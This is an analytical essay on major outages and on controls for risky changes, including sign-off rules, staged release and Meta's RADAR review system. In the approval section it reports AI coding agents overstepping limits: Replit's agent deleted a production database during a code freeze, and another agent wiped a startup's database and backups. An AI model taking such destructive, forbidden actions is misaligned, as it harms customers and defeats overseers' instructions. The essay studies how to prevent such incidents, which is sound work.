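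Amazon published a correction saying that the meeting had reviewed a few unrelated outages from a single week, only one of which involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. None of the outages involved AI-written code. Amazon described the cause of the one incident as "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

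That last claim is too strong if the advice led to the error, as Amazon's own description suggests. Bad advice would then explain why the error occurred, and weak limits on its spread would explain the size of the outage. Still, Amazon's emphasis on the spread fits the Cloudflare outages, in which the delivery system turned a single mistake into a global failure.

The note and Amazon's correction contradict each other less than the coverage implied, and both could be accurate. The note described a trend over several months, which Roytburg says began in the third quarter of 2025, while the correction covered one week. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written code", since it can include a change that an engineer typed by hand on an agent's advice. Whether there really was a trend depends on the earlier incidents, which the correction doesn't discuss.

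### A rule that Amazon says does not exist

The exact wording of the sign-off rule is uncertain. A mailing-list copy of the Financial Times article says junior and mid-level engineers "require" senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, while a news item based on the same article, *Amazon is putting more guardrails around AI coding after AWS outages*, says they "will now require" it. The first wording could describe an existing practice, but the second describes a new one. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* also treats the requirement as new, on top of the ordinary code review Amazon already had.

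Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company also said junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, which would rule out an existing requirement as well as a new one. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president whose note reportedly contained the rule, may have proposed something that Amazon never adopted, or a rule for only some teams. According to documents that CNBC obtained and Roytburg cites, he also wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the shopping site.

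Amazon does confirm a different measure, mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers use), which it introduced after the December incident. This requires a second person's review when someone gets access to change a live system, whether or not AI is involved. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't define a "peer" or say whether the requirement covers access for AI agents.

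Later company statements also give little support to a rule based on AI use. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) announced in October that a revised guideline for engineers puts the outcome above the choice of tools. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human review of AI actions unreliable because people are "not terribly consistent".

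### The case for a senior approver

There are good arguments for the rule, whatever its status at Amazon. Senior engineers know more about the parts of the system that the diff doesn't show. They may remember that another team's program depends on a database listing, or that someone removed a protection last month. They are also more likely to recognise stale documentation, which an agent may treat as current and a new employee has no reason to doubt. The older research that linked reviewers' expertise to fewer defects after release also supports the rule, though it shows only a correlation.

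Accountability is another reason to require a senior engineer's approval. An engineer who submits an agent's work may not be able to explain it, and a colleague of the same rank may hesitate to press them for an explanation. A senior engineer has the authority to refuse the change, and a reason to question it if they will be named as the approver when something breaks. But a senior engineer with 40 changes waiting may not have time to think about each one, and then the rule may only determine whom the company blames.

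The rule would also slow the release of changes, which could reduce harm even if senior engineers noticed nothing that other reviewers miss. Senior engineers have little spare time, so some changes would have to wait, and developers would have a reason to submit fewer changes or combine them. This benefit would be lost if senior engineers cleared the queue by reading faster, because just as many changes would go through with less scrutiny.

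That seems more likely when managers also want faster delivery. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, although Amazon disputes that the cuts increased outages. If the engineers are right, the reviewers the rule depends on already had less time. A company that mainly wants fewer changes could limit deployments directly, without taking up its most experienced reviewers' time.

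### Testing the rule on Amazon's incidents

In the December incident, a knowledgeable second person would probably have stopped a request to delete the environment, because the danger lay in the deletion itself rather than in an obscure interaction with another product. But under the reported rule, the request might not have gone to a second person. The rule covers changes by junior and mid-level staff, and Amazon hasn't disclosed the engineer's rank. An agent that uses an engineer's permissions to act directly on a live system may also never open a pull request, so a rule enforced through code review would miss it. Amazon's production-access review fits this case better, if it covers agents and the reviewer checks how much the role allows. Correcting the role's permissions in advance would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to notice it.

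The outdated wiki is a better case for senior sign-off. A reviewer who knew the system might have seen that the advice described an older arrangement, and asking where it came from could have been enough to catch the mistake. But the rule would have required a review only if the engineer was junior enough to need approval and said that an AI tool had helped. Advice read in a chat window doesn't appear in a diff, so a rule for AI-assisted changes relies on people to report that they used AI. Amazon also calls the mistake a "team" error, which could mean that several people had already accepted the advice.

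Whether the sign-off rule would have prevented the six-hour outage of 5 March depends partly on whether AI contributed to the faulty deployment, and accounts differ on that. The rule covers AI-assisted changes, so it might have applied only if AI was involved. Even then, outsiders can't judge whether a senior engineer would have spotted the fault, because Amazon has described it only as an erroneous deployment. There is no full public postmortem for the retail outages, and The Stack counts only about one a year on AWS's incident page.

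### What approval can prevent

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when no one is supposed to change anything. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) cites the case as one that needs no statistics. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and no effective approval step prevented the agent from changing the database.

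This is close to the ideal case for human approval. A person asked during a freeze to approve deleting the production database can refuse without understanding regular expressions or another team's code. The request contains the decisive fact, and refusing it prevents all of the harm, which matters most when an action is hard to undo. Reviewers of the changes that set off the 2025 global outages had neither advantage, because those changes looked reasonable and the danger lay outside the changes themselves.

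Adding an approval prompt may not be enough. Anthropic's testers approved more than 86% of clearly dangerous commands when these appeared among routine ones. Prompts have to be rare enough that people read them, and the system has to enforce the answer. If an agent's credentials can delete the database, a freeze or an approval rule works only as long as the agent follows it. Withholding delete permission until a second person grants it stops a mistaken agent.

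In April 2026, an AI agent caused a 30-hour outage by deleting a startup's production database. According to Woodruff, it deleted the database and all of its volume backups in nine seconds, with one call to a cloud provider. A person watching the agent work would have been too slow to stop it, and could have prevented the deletion only by refusing the call beforehand.

### The outages of November 2026

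Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines and the National Security Agency, renewing suspicion that AI was causing such failures. According to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the US government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

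Microsoft's failure closely resembled Google Cloud's in 2025. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a July update to the company's network gateway servers passed load testing and ran worldwide for more than three months. The tests had focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect did less damage. On 12 November, traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, moved to the servers that also carry email while some capacity was out of service. Overloaded servers failed and passed their traffic to others, and within two hours more than 80% were unresponsive. Microsoft's usual rollback methods couldn't quickly remove a change that was several months old. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

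Microsoft's preliminary report had attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem from the day before, but the final report (Microsoft, 2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. According to the final report, the maintenance, the extra Teams traffic and the North American peak would together have been harmless without the defect. Woodruff notes that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. A senior approver in July could have helped by asking which machines the load tests used, but passing tests would have given the approver little reason to ask.

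The FAA's outage on 13 November began with a router. Radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the government halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The head of the FAA placed more emphasis on the installation when he testified to Congress on 1 December. He said that technicians had tried and failed to install the device in October, and that when they returned, it again had trouble connecting, but a technician "forced it through" (MPR News, 2026, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*).

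Neither explanation involves AI, but the case is relevant to approval because the person doing the work had a warning. A rule requiring a second opinion before retrying a failed installation might have prevented the incident. It might also have made no difference, because a supervisor could easily have seen the upgrade as routine. L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control.

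AI's documented connection to the outages is indirect. AI models have found thousands of software flaws, and organisations are hurrying to patch them before attackers can use them. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the disruptions on companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. Patching can't explain all the disruptions, because the FAA was upgrading old equipment, not fixing a security flaw. When a change does fix a security flaw, requiring senior approval leaves the flaw open while the patch waits for a reviewer.

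### Why incidents give no failure rate

Woodruff argues that companies are shipping code faster than they can review it, but concedes that no one can point to an outage that AI-written code caused. This is limited reassurance, since companies rarely disclose whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code. Attribution also depends on definitions. The wiki incident counts as AI-related if bad advice from an AI is enough, but not if an AI must have written the code. Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer the narrower definition because it sells Kiro, while news outlets have a reason to prefer the wider one because AI failures attract readers.

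Even if nobody disputed which incidents AI-assisted changes caused, those incidents alone wouldn't show whether such changes are riskier than others. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes and has ten incidents, five of them from AI-assisted changes. If 800 of the changes were AI-assisted, their incident rate is about 0.6%, compared with 2.5% for the rest. If only 200 were, the two rates swap. Amazon has published neither the number of AI-assisted changes nor the number of incidents they caused, so readers can't calculate these rates for Amazon.

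Broader counts have the same problem. Woodruff cites a tracker with 63 significant outages at four large cloud companies since 2020, 19 of them in 2026. The other 44 average about seven a year, so 2026 looks much worse, but the companies may also have made far more changes.

He also cites an incident rate from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Faros examined about 22,000 developers and found that production incidents per pull request rose 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily, to about 3.4 times the earlier rate. This is more informative than any single outage, but teams that adopt AI quickly may also have taken on riskier work or started recording incidents more carefully. In contrast, He and colleagues found that the revert share at one company stayed steady as its AI use grew. The two results may both be right, since reverts and incidents measure different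 things, but neither study isolates the effect of human approval.

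## Controls that act after approval

After its two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare put most of its repair effort into controls that act after someone approves a change. The repair programme, Code Orange: Fail Small, took priority over all other work at the company and ran from December 2025 until spring 2026. Such controls don't require anyone to foresee how a change will interact with the deployed state. But they work only if the fault shows up in something the company measures while the change still affects few users.

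### How Cloudflare now releases a setting

Cloudflare had released software in stages for years through a system it calls Health Mediated Deployment. Teams could do the same for configuration changes, but each had to build much of the tooling itself, and many changes went out instantly. The company therefore built Snapstone, which it described in May 2026. Snapstone bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it gradually. The package can hold a data file, like the one behind the November outage, or a single control flag, like the one behind December's. Packaging also provides a definite earlier version to roll back to.

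The team that owns a service decides in advance which measures count as success or failure, how the release will proceed, and what happens if it fails. Choosing the measures may be the hardest part. In November, an error count would have shown that Cloudflare's newer traffic software had failed, but perhaps not that the older software was giving every visitor a bot score of zero. To catch that, the team would have had to monitor the scores.

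The team also decides how sensitive the checks should be. Cloudflare lets teams set a low tolerance for errors even if that causes false alarms, which add up when releases are frequent. Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of Workers, its service for running customers' own programs, in one seven-day period in spring 2026. If each release went through five checks, and each check had a 1% chance of failing a sound release, the checks would wrongly stop two or three releases a week. Engineers who see mostly false alarms may start overriding the checks, much as people click through permission prompts.

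The release then begins with a small group of machines and pauses before each expansion. The length of the pause matters as much as the size of the group. Suppose a change goes to 1%, 5%, 25% and finally all of the machines, at ten-minute intervals. If the fault appears three minutes after a machine receives the change, only 1% of machines have the change by then, and if it takes 15 minutes, 5% do. If it takes 35 minutes, every machine already has the change, so the stages have not limited how many are affected.

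If a step fails its check, the rollback starts automatically, and the system can also alert the team. This could save a lot of time. In the December outage, staff began reversing the change 21 minutes after they declared an incident.

Releasing a change first to employees and free customers protects paying customers, but these early users may not use the feature that fails. In December, the first stage would have looked healthy if few of them had the affected combination of software and firewall rules.

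### What happens when a bad setting arrives anyway

The November file did so much harm because the program that read it crashed. Cloudflare's plan identifies two places where better code could have prevented this. The program could have fallen back on default values checked beforehand, or the core traffic software could have kept running without the bot detector. At worst, customers would have lost the latest fine-tuning of their bot detection.

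Under the new rules, a program that can't use a new configuration keeps the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If no old configuration is available, the program must either let traffic through without the check (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on what it protects. Losing a bot score for an hour is a nuisance, but a permission check that fails open could let strangers read private data. A firewall is a difficult case because failing closed takes down its customers' websites, while failing open lets anyone who can crash it switch off the protection. Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, quoted by Gergely in *The Pulse*, said that some services would probably let customers choose.

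Cloudflare has also begun running independent copies of some services for different groups of customers. One copy of the Workers system handles only free customers, and new versions reach it first. Unlike a staged release, separate copies keep limiting harm after the release is complete, because a crash in one leaves the others running. But they don't help if every copy receives the same bad data, as Google's regional copies of Service Control did in June 2025.

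The last group of repairs concerns access during an outage, when a network failure can lock Cloudflare's staff out of their own tools. The November outage also disabled the test that checks whether someone logging in to the customer dashboard is human, so many customers couldn't get in to change their settings. Before the programme, only a handful of staff could use the emergency access routes, which reached few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it on 7 April 2026. Wider emergency access is also a security risk, because it gives attackers more accounts worth stealing.

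### What Google promised after June 2025

Google's list of remedies, which Ventrata reprinted, overlaps with Cloudflare's but begins with the software. Google said it would put every change to its critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default. Engineers would then turn the new code on region by region and project by project, starting with Google's own projects. A flag lets engineers control when new code runs, while a staged release only controls which machines have it. Before the June outage, for example, the new quota check had reached every region without running in any of them.

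Flags have limits too. Hochstein doubts that a flag would have exposed this fault, and a flag is itself a setting that can cause an outage if it is set wrongly. On 19 May 2025, less than a month before the Service Control failure, Google's service for renting virtual machines was disrupted for 8 hours and 42 minutes. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) traces the disruption to a configuration change that mistakenly disabled a feature flag.

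Better error handling looks like the stronger remedy because no one has to predict what will trigger the fault. If the quota check had skipped records with missing values, the blank fields would have done little harm whenever they arrived. Google also promised to divide Service Control into modules, so that requests still go through when one check fails. The division is important because ignoring permissions could expose customers' data, whereas ignoring quotas for an hour might use up some of Google's capacity.

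Google's most striking promise is to copy global data to its regions gradually, even when the business needs near-instant consistency. Quotas apply worldwide, so two regions may enforce different limits on the same customer during each update. Google evidently accepts this inconsistency. But it published this list the day after the outage, so the list is evidence only of what its engineers thought would help, not of what they have built or how well it works.

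### Why the 2019 repairs left a gap

Cloudflare was staging software releases well before 2025. Willison (2019) describes the sequence in use at the time of the firewall outage: a site called DOG for employees, then sites called PIG for free customers, then a final stage called Canary. Firewall rules skipped most of these stages. After the outage, Graham-Cumming promised to release rules in stages too, while keeping instant global release for active attacks.

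Cloudflare's 2019 promise covered only firewall rules, but the danger lay in the delivery system, which carried many kinds of changes. In 2025, Cloudflare's other settings still went everywhere within seconds. The November outage began with a bot-detection file and the December outage with a kill switch, so both could have happened even if Cloudflare had kept its promise.

Emergency access was also a known weakness. In 2019, staff locked out of internal tools had to use a bypass they seldom needed, and Surfing Complexity quotes Graham-Cumming's note that they should practise using it more. Cloudflare reported in 2025 that lack of access to tools had again delayed repairs in both of that year's outages.

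The 2025 plan was broader and covered any configuration change to the network. Cloudflare meant to finish by the end of March 2026 and took a few weeks longer. The result is also narrower than the plan, since instant release has ended only "in most cases" and only for the company's internal changes. The completion report doesn't mention staged release for changes that customers make to their own settings, which in December 2025 still spread worldwide within seconds. Customer configuration can also start an outage, as it did twice in October 2025 at Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers websites and filters their traffic.

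Gergely says companies put off building staged release for every setting partly because the work can take months, staged release slows every later deployment, and nobody notices the outages it prevents. He thinks it makes little sense for small companies that need to change their products quickly.

Some changes also reach every machine without anyone deploying them that day. Gergely cites a 2023 outage that cost the monitoring company Datadog $5 million, when machines on three clouds installed the same operating system update in the same period. Spreading the machines across three clouds didn't help because they all had the same update schedule.

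### Whether security fixes can wait

The main objection to staging is that attackers can strike while a protective change is still being rolled out. In May 2019 Cloudflare used its fast route to release a rule protecting customers against a serious flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. If that rule had taken a day to move through stages, many customers would have been exposed for most of the day. The changes behind the July 2019 and December 2025 outages were also part of defending customers against attacks.

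However, neither outage involved a harmful change that needed to go out quickly. The July 2019 rule was routine. The December change only switched off a testing tool, while Cloudflare was rolling out the protection against the React flaw gradually, as it reported at the time.

The outage of 19 July 2024 followed a similar pattern, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes its release as "part of regular operations". Both companies were also using a delivery route built to counter new threats quickly for routine work.

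These cases support Cloudflare's view that near-instant release is often useful but "rarely necessary". They are a biased sample, though, because nobody writes a postmortem when an urgent rule goes out in seconds and stops an attack. Neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike says how many attacks its customers avoided because an update arrived within seconds rather than hours, so that benefit cannot be weighed against the outages.

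Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) write in *Azure Front Door* that the Microsoft service updates its attack signatures daily, in several stages, with a waiting time of more than 12 hours. A half-day delay is evidently tolerable for routine updates to a large commercial firewall, but it could be too long for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

One compromise, which Graham-Cumming proposed in 2019, is to stage changes by default and keep a separate route for emergencies. The risk is that people use the emergency route for other things. Before the first of the two Azure Front Door outages, on 9 October 2025, for example, the service's protection system had correctly stopped some faulty customer data from spreading. Engineers then cleaned up the stuck records by hand, which bypassed the protection, and the data caused failures mainly in Europe (about 6%) and Africa (about 16%).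 Microsoft decided to allow no bypass in future, even for internal maintenance.

An emergency route could instead shorten the waits and keep the checks. The December fault broke every affected request from the start, so running the change for a few minutes on a small but representative group of machines would probably have revealed it. Customers would have remained exposed to the security flaw for those minutes, which seems a small risk unless an attack is already under way.

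Kill switches are harder to fit into this scheme because people use them when something is already going wrong and any delay prolongs the harm. A useful test is whether the system has been in the resulting state before. A rollback returns the system to a configuration that worked recently, but December's kill switch put the firewall into a state it had never been in, so using the switch carried the risk of a new change.

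### A fault that outlasted the stages

The second Azure Front Door outage, on 29 October 2025, is the clearest example of staged release failing to catch a fault. Two versions of Microsoft's management software processed a series of customer changes and produced data that the servers couldn't handle properly. The data went through every stage and passed every health check.

The health check missed the bug because it finished before the faulty code ran. Each server loaded the new configuration, began using it, and reported success. It cleared the old configuration from memory later, and the bug was in the code that cleared it. At that time a release took about five to ten minutes, so the change had spread worldwide before the servers began to crash.

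Because the release had apparently succeeded, the system also saved the bad configuration as its "last known good" version, which an automatic rollback would restore. The crash also slowed recovery by taking down the process that controlled each server. Restarting it meant reloading hundreds of thousands of customer configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

Microsoft lengthened the waits somewhat to give slow faults more time to appear, adding stages and raising the total release time to about 45 minutes. It also made the faults appear sooner. Servers now finish processing a new configuration, including the clearing, before they report success. Tiwari and colleagues say that this exposes any problem with incompatible data within ten seconds at each stage. Making faults appear sooner is probably the better repair, because no fixed wait is long enough for every fault.

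Microsoft also planned to give every server a separate process, the "Food Taster", which loads each new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. If the configuration crashes this process, the rest of the server never receives it. The company also made it possible to return to any earlier saved version, so a single bad save no longer ruins the rollback.

Two later incidents show that a health check can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a system. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a pause on operating system updates expired on 30 September 2026, and many network gateways began updating within a short time. The gateways work in redundant pairs or groups so that one can carry traffic while another restarts. But the system marked restarted gateways as healthy before they had recovered their routing data, and then restarted their partners. Some customers lost their connections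 completely. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts to fetch new data, the gateways switched to their last good configuration, and this time the fallback worked.

A day earlier, a health check in Sweden had been too strict. It failed any server that couldn't connect to a shared database, which triggered an automatic restart. When a surge of traffic used up the available connections, healthy servers kept restarting, which left fewer to handle the load. Customers had trouble with Azure's AI services for almost six hours. Engineers added servers and computing power, but this had little effect, and the service recovered only when they changed the health check.

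### An automatic check that passed a bad file

CrowdStrike's outage had the opposite cause from Microsoft's. The fault appeared almost at once, but CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages, which could have contained it. The company's security program, called the sensor, runs deep inside Windows, where a crash can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends it data files with new rules for recognising attacks.

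CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how one such file got through. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first rules of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value for that input. When the sensor tried to read it, it read past the end of its list and crashed.

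An automatic validator had already compared the rule in the file with the definition, which wrongly listed 21 inputs for the sensor, and found no problem. A person checking the file against the same definition would have reached the same conclusion. Loading the file on one real machine would have been a better test.

Past success also made CrowdStrike overconfident. Its preliminary review, in a copy from Publicnow (2024), gives three reasons for releasing the file: the original tests in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of earlier rules. Reviewers of Cloudflare's firewall rules may likewise have trusted patterns that had never caused trouble.

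Staging would probably have limited the CrowdStrike outage to a small group of machines. Machines crashed the next time Windows reported a common kind of event, so the first ones to receive the update would have failed quickly. It took ten days for about 99% of Windows sensors to come back online. CrowdStrike now releases updates in stages with waiting periods, tests every new rule before release, and lets customers decide when and where to install updates. It also corrected the sensor so that a missing input no longer causes a crash.

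| Outage | Staged release? | When the fault appeared | What the automatic checks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | No | Almost at once | The validator relied on a wrong definition |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Yes, over 5 to 10 minutes | After the release had finished | Servers reported success before the faulty code ran |
| Cloudflare, 20 February 2026 | Not for changes to customers' addresses | As soon as a scheduled task ran | Tests didn't cover the task acting by itself |

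### The repair that caused an outage

The Cloudflare outage of 20 February 2026 came from the repair programme. Some customers own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and have Cloudflare announce them to the rest of the internet. When a customer wanted to withdraw a prefix, Cloudflare's staff removed it by hand, directly on live data. The company considered this risky and wrote a program to automate it.

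Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the program was supposed to regularly request a list of prefixes awaiting deletion. Its request included the label `pending_delete` but gave it no value. The server treated the empty label as if it were absent and returned every customer's prefixes, and the program started deleting them all.

Code review and initial testing went well, but they focused on the steps a customer would follow to make a change, not on a program making changes by itself. An engineer merged the code on 5 February, 15 days before it went live. The release finished at 17:46 UTC and the program first ran at 17:56, so a health check that ended with the release would have found nothing wrong.

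An engineer stopped the program at 18:46, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes. The damage was limited only because the program worked through its list gradually. Assuming a steady pace, it removed 22 prefixes a minute and would have taken about three and a quarter hours to withdraw them all. An automatic limit of, say, 50 withdrawals would have stopped it in a little over two minutes. Cloudflare has promised a limit of this kind, which would halt any process that withdraws or deletes prefixes too quickly.

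Many customers could restore their own service from the dashboard. For about 300 prefixes, the program had also deleted related settings, which engineers had to send back to every machine in the network. Tuber and Trumic put the whole incident at 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline, which ends at 23:03, gives 5 hours and 7 minutes. A system for quickly restoring an earlier state was being built but was not yet in use.

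Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, considers that kind of gap unavoidable, since a known risk remains until its repair is ready. He adds that deleting things is always dangerous, because it is hard to be completely sure nothing still uses them, but that leaving them in place is risky too. Cloudflare hadn't yet applied staged release to this system, so the outage doesn't show that staged release fails. It does show that introducing such controls requires many changes to sensitive systems, each of which can go wrong.

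### Cloudflare's record since May 2026

Cloudflare says that the completed work would have prevented both of its 2025 global outages. This is convincing for November, because two separate controls would both have had to fail. The servers would now reject an unreadable file and keep the old one, and a staged release would have exposed the problem early. The claim is a little weaker for December, because it depends on whether the first stage would have included customers with the affected combination of software and rules. Cloudflare also knew exactly what had gone wrong in both cases when it designed the repairs, and a fault that nobody has seen before would be a harder test.

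The public record since then is encouraging but limited. Cloudflare appears to have had no global outage between May and early December 2026, though smaller failures have continued. outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026) records a partial outage of the customer dashboard on 26 November that didn't affect cached files or security features. The network also slowed in two cities on 3 December, according to outages.live's *Network Performance Issues in Dallas and Amsterdam* (2026).

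Seven months without a global outage could easily be luck. If such outages happened at random at an average rate of two a year, a seven-month period would have none about 31% of the time. At one a year, it would have none 56% of the time.

Counts of smaller incidents don't show whether the programme is working either. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026) lists 78 to 101 incidents in each full month from April to October, with the most in October. But Pingoru began tracking Cloudflare only in April, so it has no earlier figures for comparison, and it counts a two-minute problem in one region the same as a major failure. A successful programme might not lower the count, because a change that fails on 1% of machines can still appear as an incident.

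Cloudflare could provide much better evidence from its own logs. It has published how many deployments the Workers system started in one week, but not how many of those the health checks stopped, how many of those stops were false alarms, or how many faults got through every stage.

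## Choosing which changes a person must read

Staged release limits the harm from a bad change, but it doesn't shorten the queue of changes waiting for a reviewer. At Meta, where code volume has outgrown reviewers' time, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) lets some changes skip that queue. Adams and colleagues described it in May 2026, when it was handling up to 25,000 changes a day. At five minutes each, reviewing that many by hand would take about 2,080 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 260 people.

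### How a change passes through RADAR

RADAR first sorts changes by source. Some come from programs that apply a fixed rule, such as moving code from an old interface to a new one. People vet the rule once, and the resulting changes then need no individual review. When a language model writes the edits, the results vary, so RADAR checks each change. The strictest conditions apply to RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance, which works from runbooks, prepared prompts that each cover one kind of job, such as removing unused code.

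A runbook's changes can skip human review only if, over the previous 60 days, they caused no production incidents and people rejected or reverted few of them. The runbook must also have released a minimum number of changes, which Adams and colleagues don't disclose. That number matters because the true incident rate could still plausibly be as high as 1% after 300 changes without an incident, but only 0.1% after 3,000. Some faults also take longer than 60 days to appear. The bug behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage had been running worldwide for more than three months.

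RADAR then applies fixed exclusions. Open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law (SOX) and code that requires additional reviews always go to a person. Meta also permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas.

Next, a learned model gives each change a Diff Risk Score, an estimate of how likely the change is to cause an incident. For runbooks with an established safety record, changes in the safest 50% can continue. The limit is the safest 20% for most other AI sources and normally the safest 5% for changes written by people. Organisations within Meta can set their own limits. Adams and colleagues write that one has loosened its limit so far that the score effectively no longer filters automated changes, although elsewhere they give a 50% limit for the same organisation.

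A language model then reads the code itself, much as Anthropic's classifier reads commands. It looks for safe kinds of edit, such as formatting or added tests, and for warning signs, such as a logic error or a security weakness. If it finds even one warning sign, the change goes to a person. If it finds none, it approves the change when every edit is of a safe kind and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

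Approved changes from automated sources wait for a set delay, during which a person can still reject them. If no one has time to review a change, it goes ahead, which reverses the usual default. Adams and colleagues don't report how long the delay is or how many objections there were. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, with higher limits for those that have proved safe.

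Changes written by people follow a similar route. If a change passes the checks, its author can release it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. A change that passes stricter checks can skip the later review too.

### What the risk score separates

Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes and 100 of them cause incidents.

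| | Cause an incident | Harmless | Total | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 940 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,960 | 9,000 | 0.44% |

A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, and this ratio holds whatever the overall incident rate. Reviewers with time for 1,000 changes would see 60 dangerous ones if they read the flagged group, but only about ten if they chose at random. However, another 40 dangerous changes would go unflagged, and 94% of what the reviewers read would still be harmless. People may catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare.

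The score identifies risky changes better than experts' lists of risky code do. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) compared the two on past changes at Meta in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*. The folders that experts considered most dangerous accounted for 27.3% of changes and 38% of those that caused incidents. A statistical model that flagged the same share of changes caught 60.8% of those that caused incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) reports that a similar model caught 27.9% when it flagged only 10% of changes, and that a language model caught 1.52 times as many, or about 42%. If the figures are comparable, the 60% in the RADAR example would be a large further improvement.

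RADAR's most permissive limit lets through half of all changes, so the score's performance at that level matters more. In the 2024 figures, flagging the riskier half caught about 89% of the changes that caused incidents, and the rest were in the half with lower risk scores.

### Results from 535,000 changes

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. The changes it released had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the production incident rate.

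RADAR selects low-risk changes and leaves the rest to people, so these ratios don't show that automated review is safer than human review. In the 2024 figures, which predate RADAR, changes in the riskier half were about eight times as likely to cause an incident as those in the safer half. Choosing by risk score can therefore produce most of a large gap even if both kinds of review are equally good. The exclusions and the 60-day rule would widen it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't causal, but it does show that a large company can identify a great many changes that rarely cause incidents even when no colleague reads them.

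The ratios may also make RADAR look somewhat safer than it is. Adams and colleagues express them per reviewed change, but RADAR released only 62% of the changes it reviewed. If all the reverts and incidents came from that 62%, and the comparison group contains only released changes, the true ratios are closer to one half and one thirtieth.

The paper also claims that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, since a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. DX's *What are code reviews even for*, an article in a developer productivity newsletter, interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a cut of about 70%. If it instead means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the cut is about 77%.

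A footnote about the incidents leaves unclear whether human review would have helped. According to the footnote, experts examined every incident and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This could mean that a reviewer would not have caught any of the faults, in which case skipping review did no harm, or only that no reviewer did catch them, which is bound to be true of changes that nobody reviewed.

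Meta also relaxed one of RADAR's limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety held steady, but their revert and incident figures cover the whole rollout and don't compare the periods before and after the limit was relaxed.

### A closer comparison at Vercel

A fairer test would compare low-risk changes that people reviewed with low-risk changes that they didn't. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web hosting company Vercel, comes close. Vercel had a language model label each pull request in one large codebase as high or low risk. Low-risk ones could merge without a person's approval, though their authors could still ask for a review. Engineers later reverted none of the 671 that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed.

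Two reverts are too few to show whether review made a difference. If it made none, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Zero reverts in 671 changes is also compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%, which is higher than the reviewed group's 0.39%. Authors probably asked for reviews of the changes they were least sure about, so the groups may have differed from the start. Vercel was also testing its own agent.

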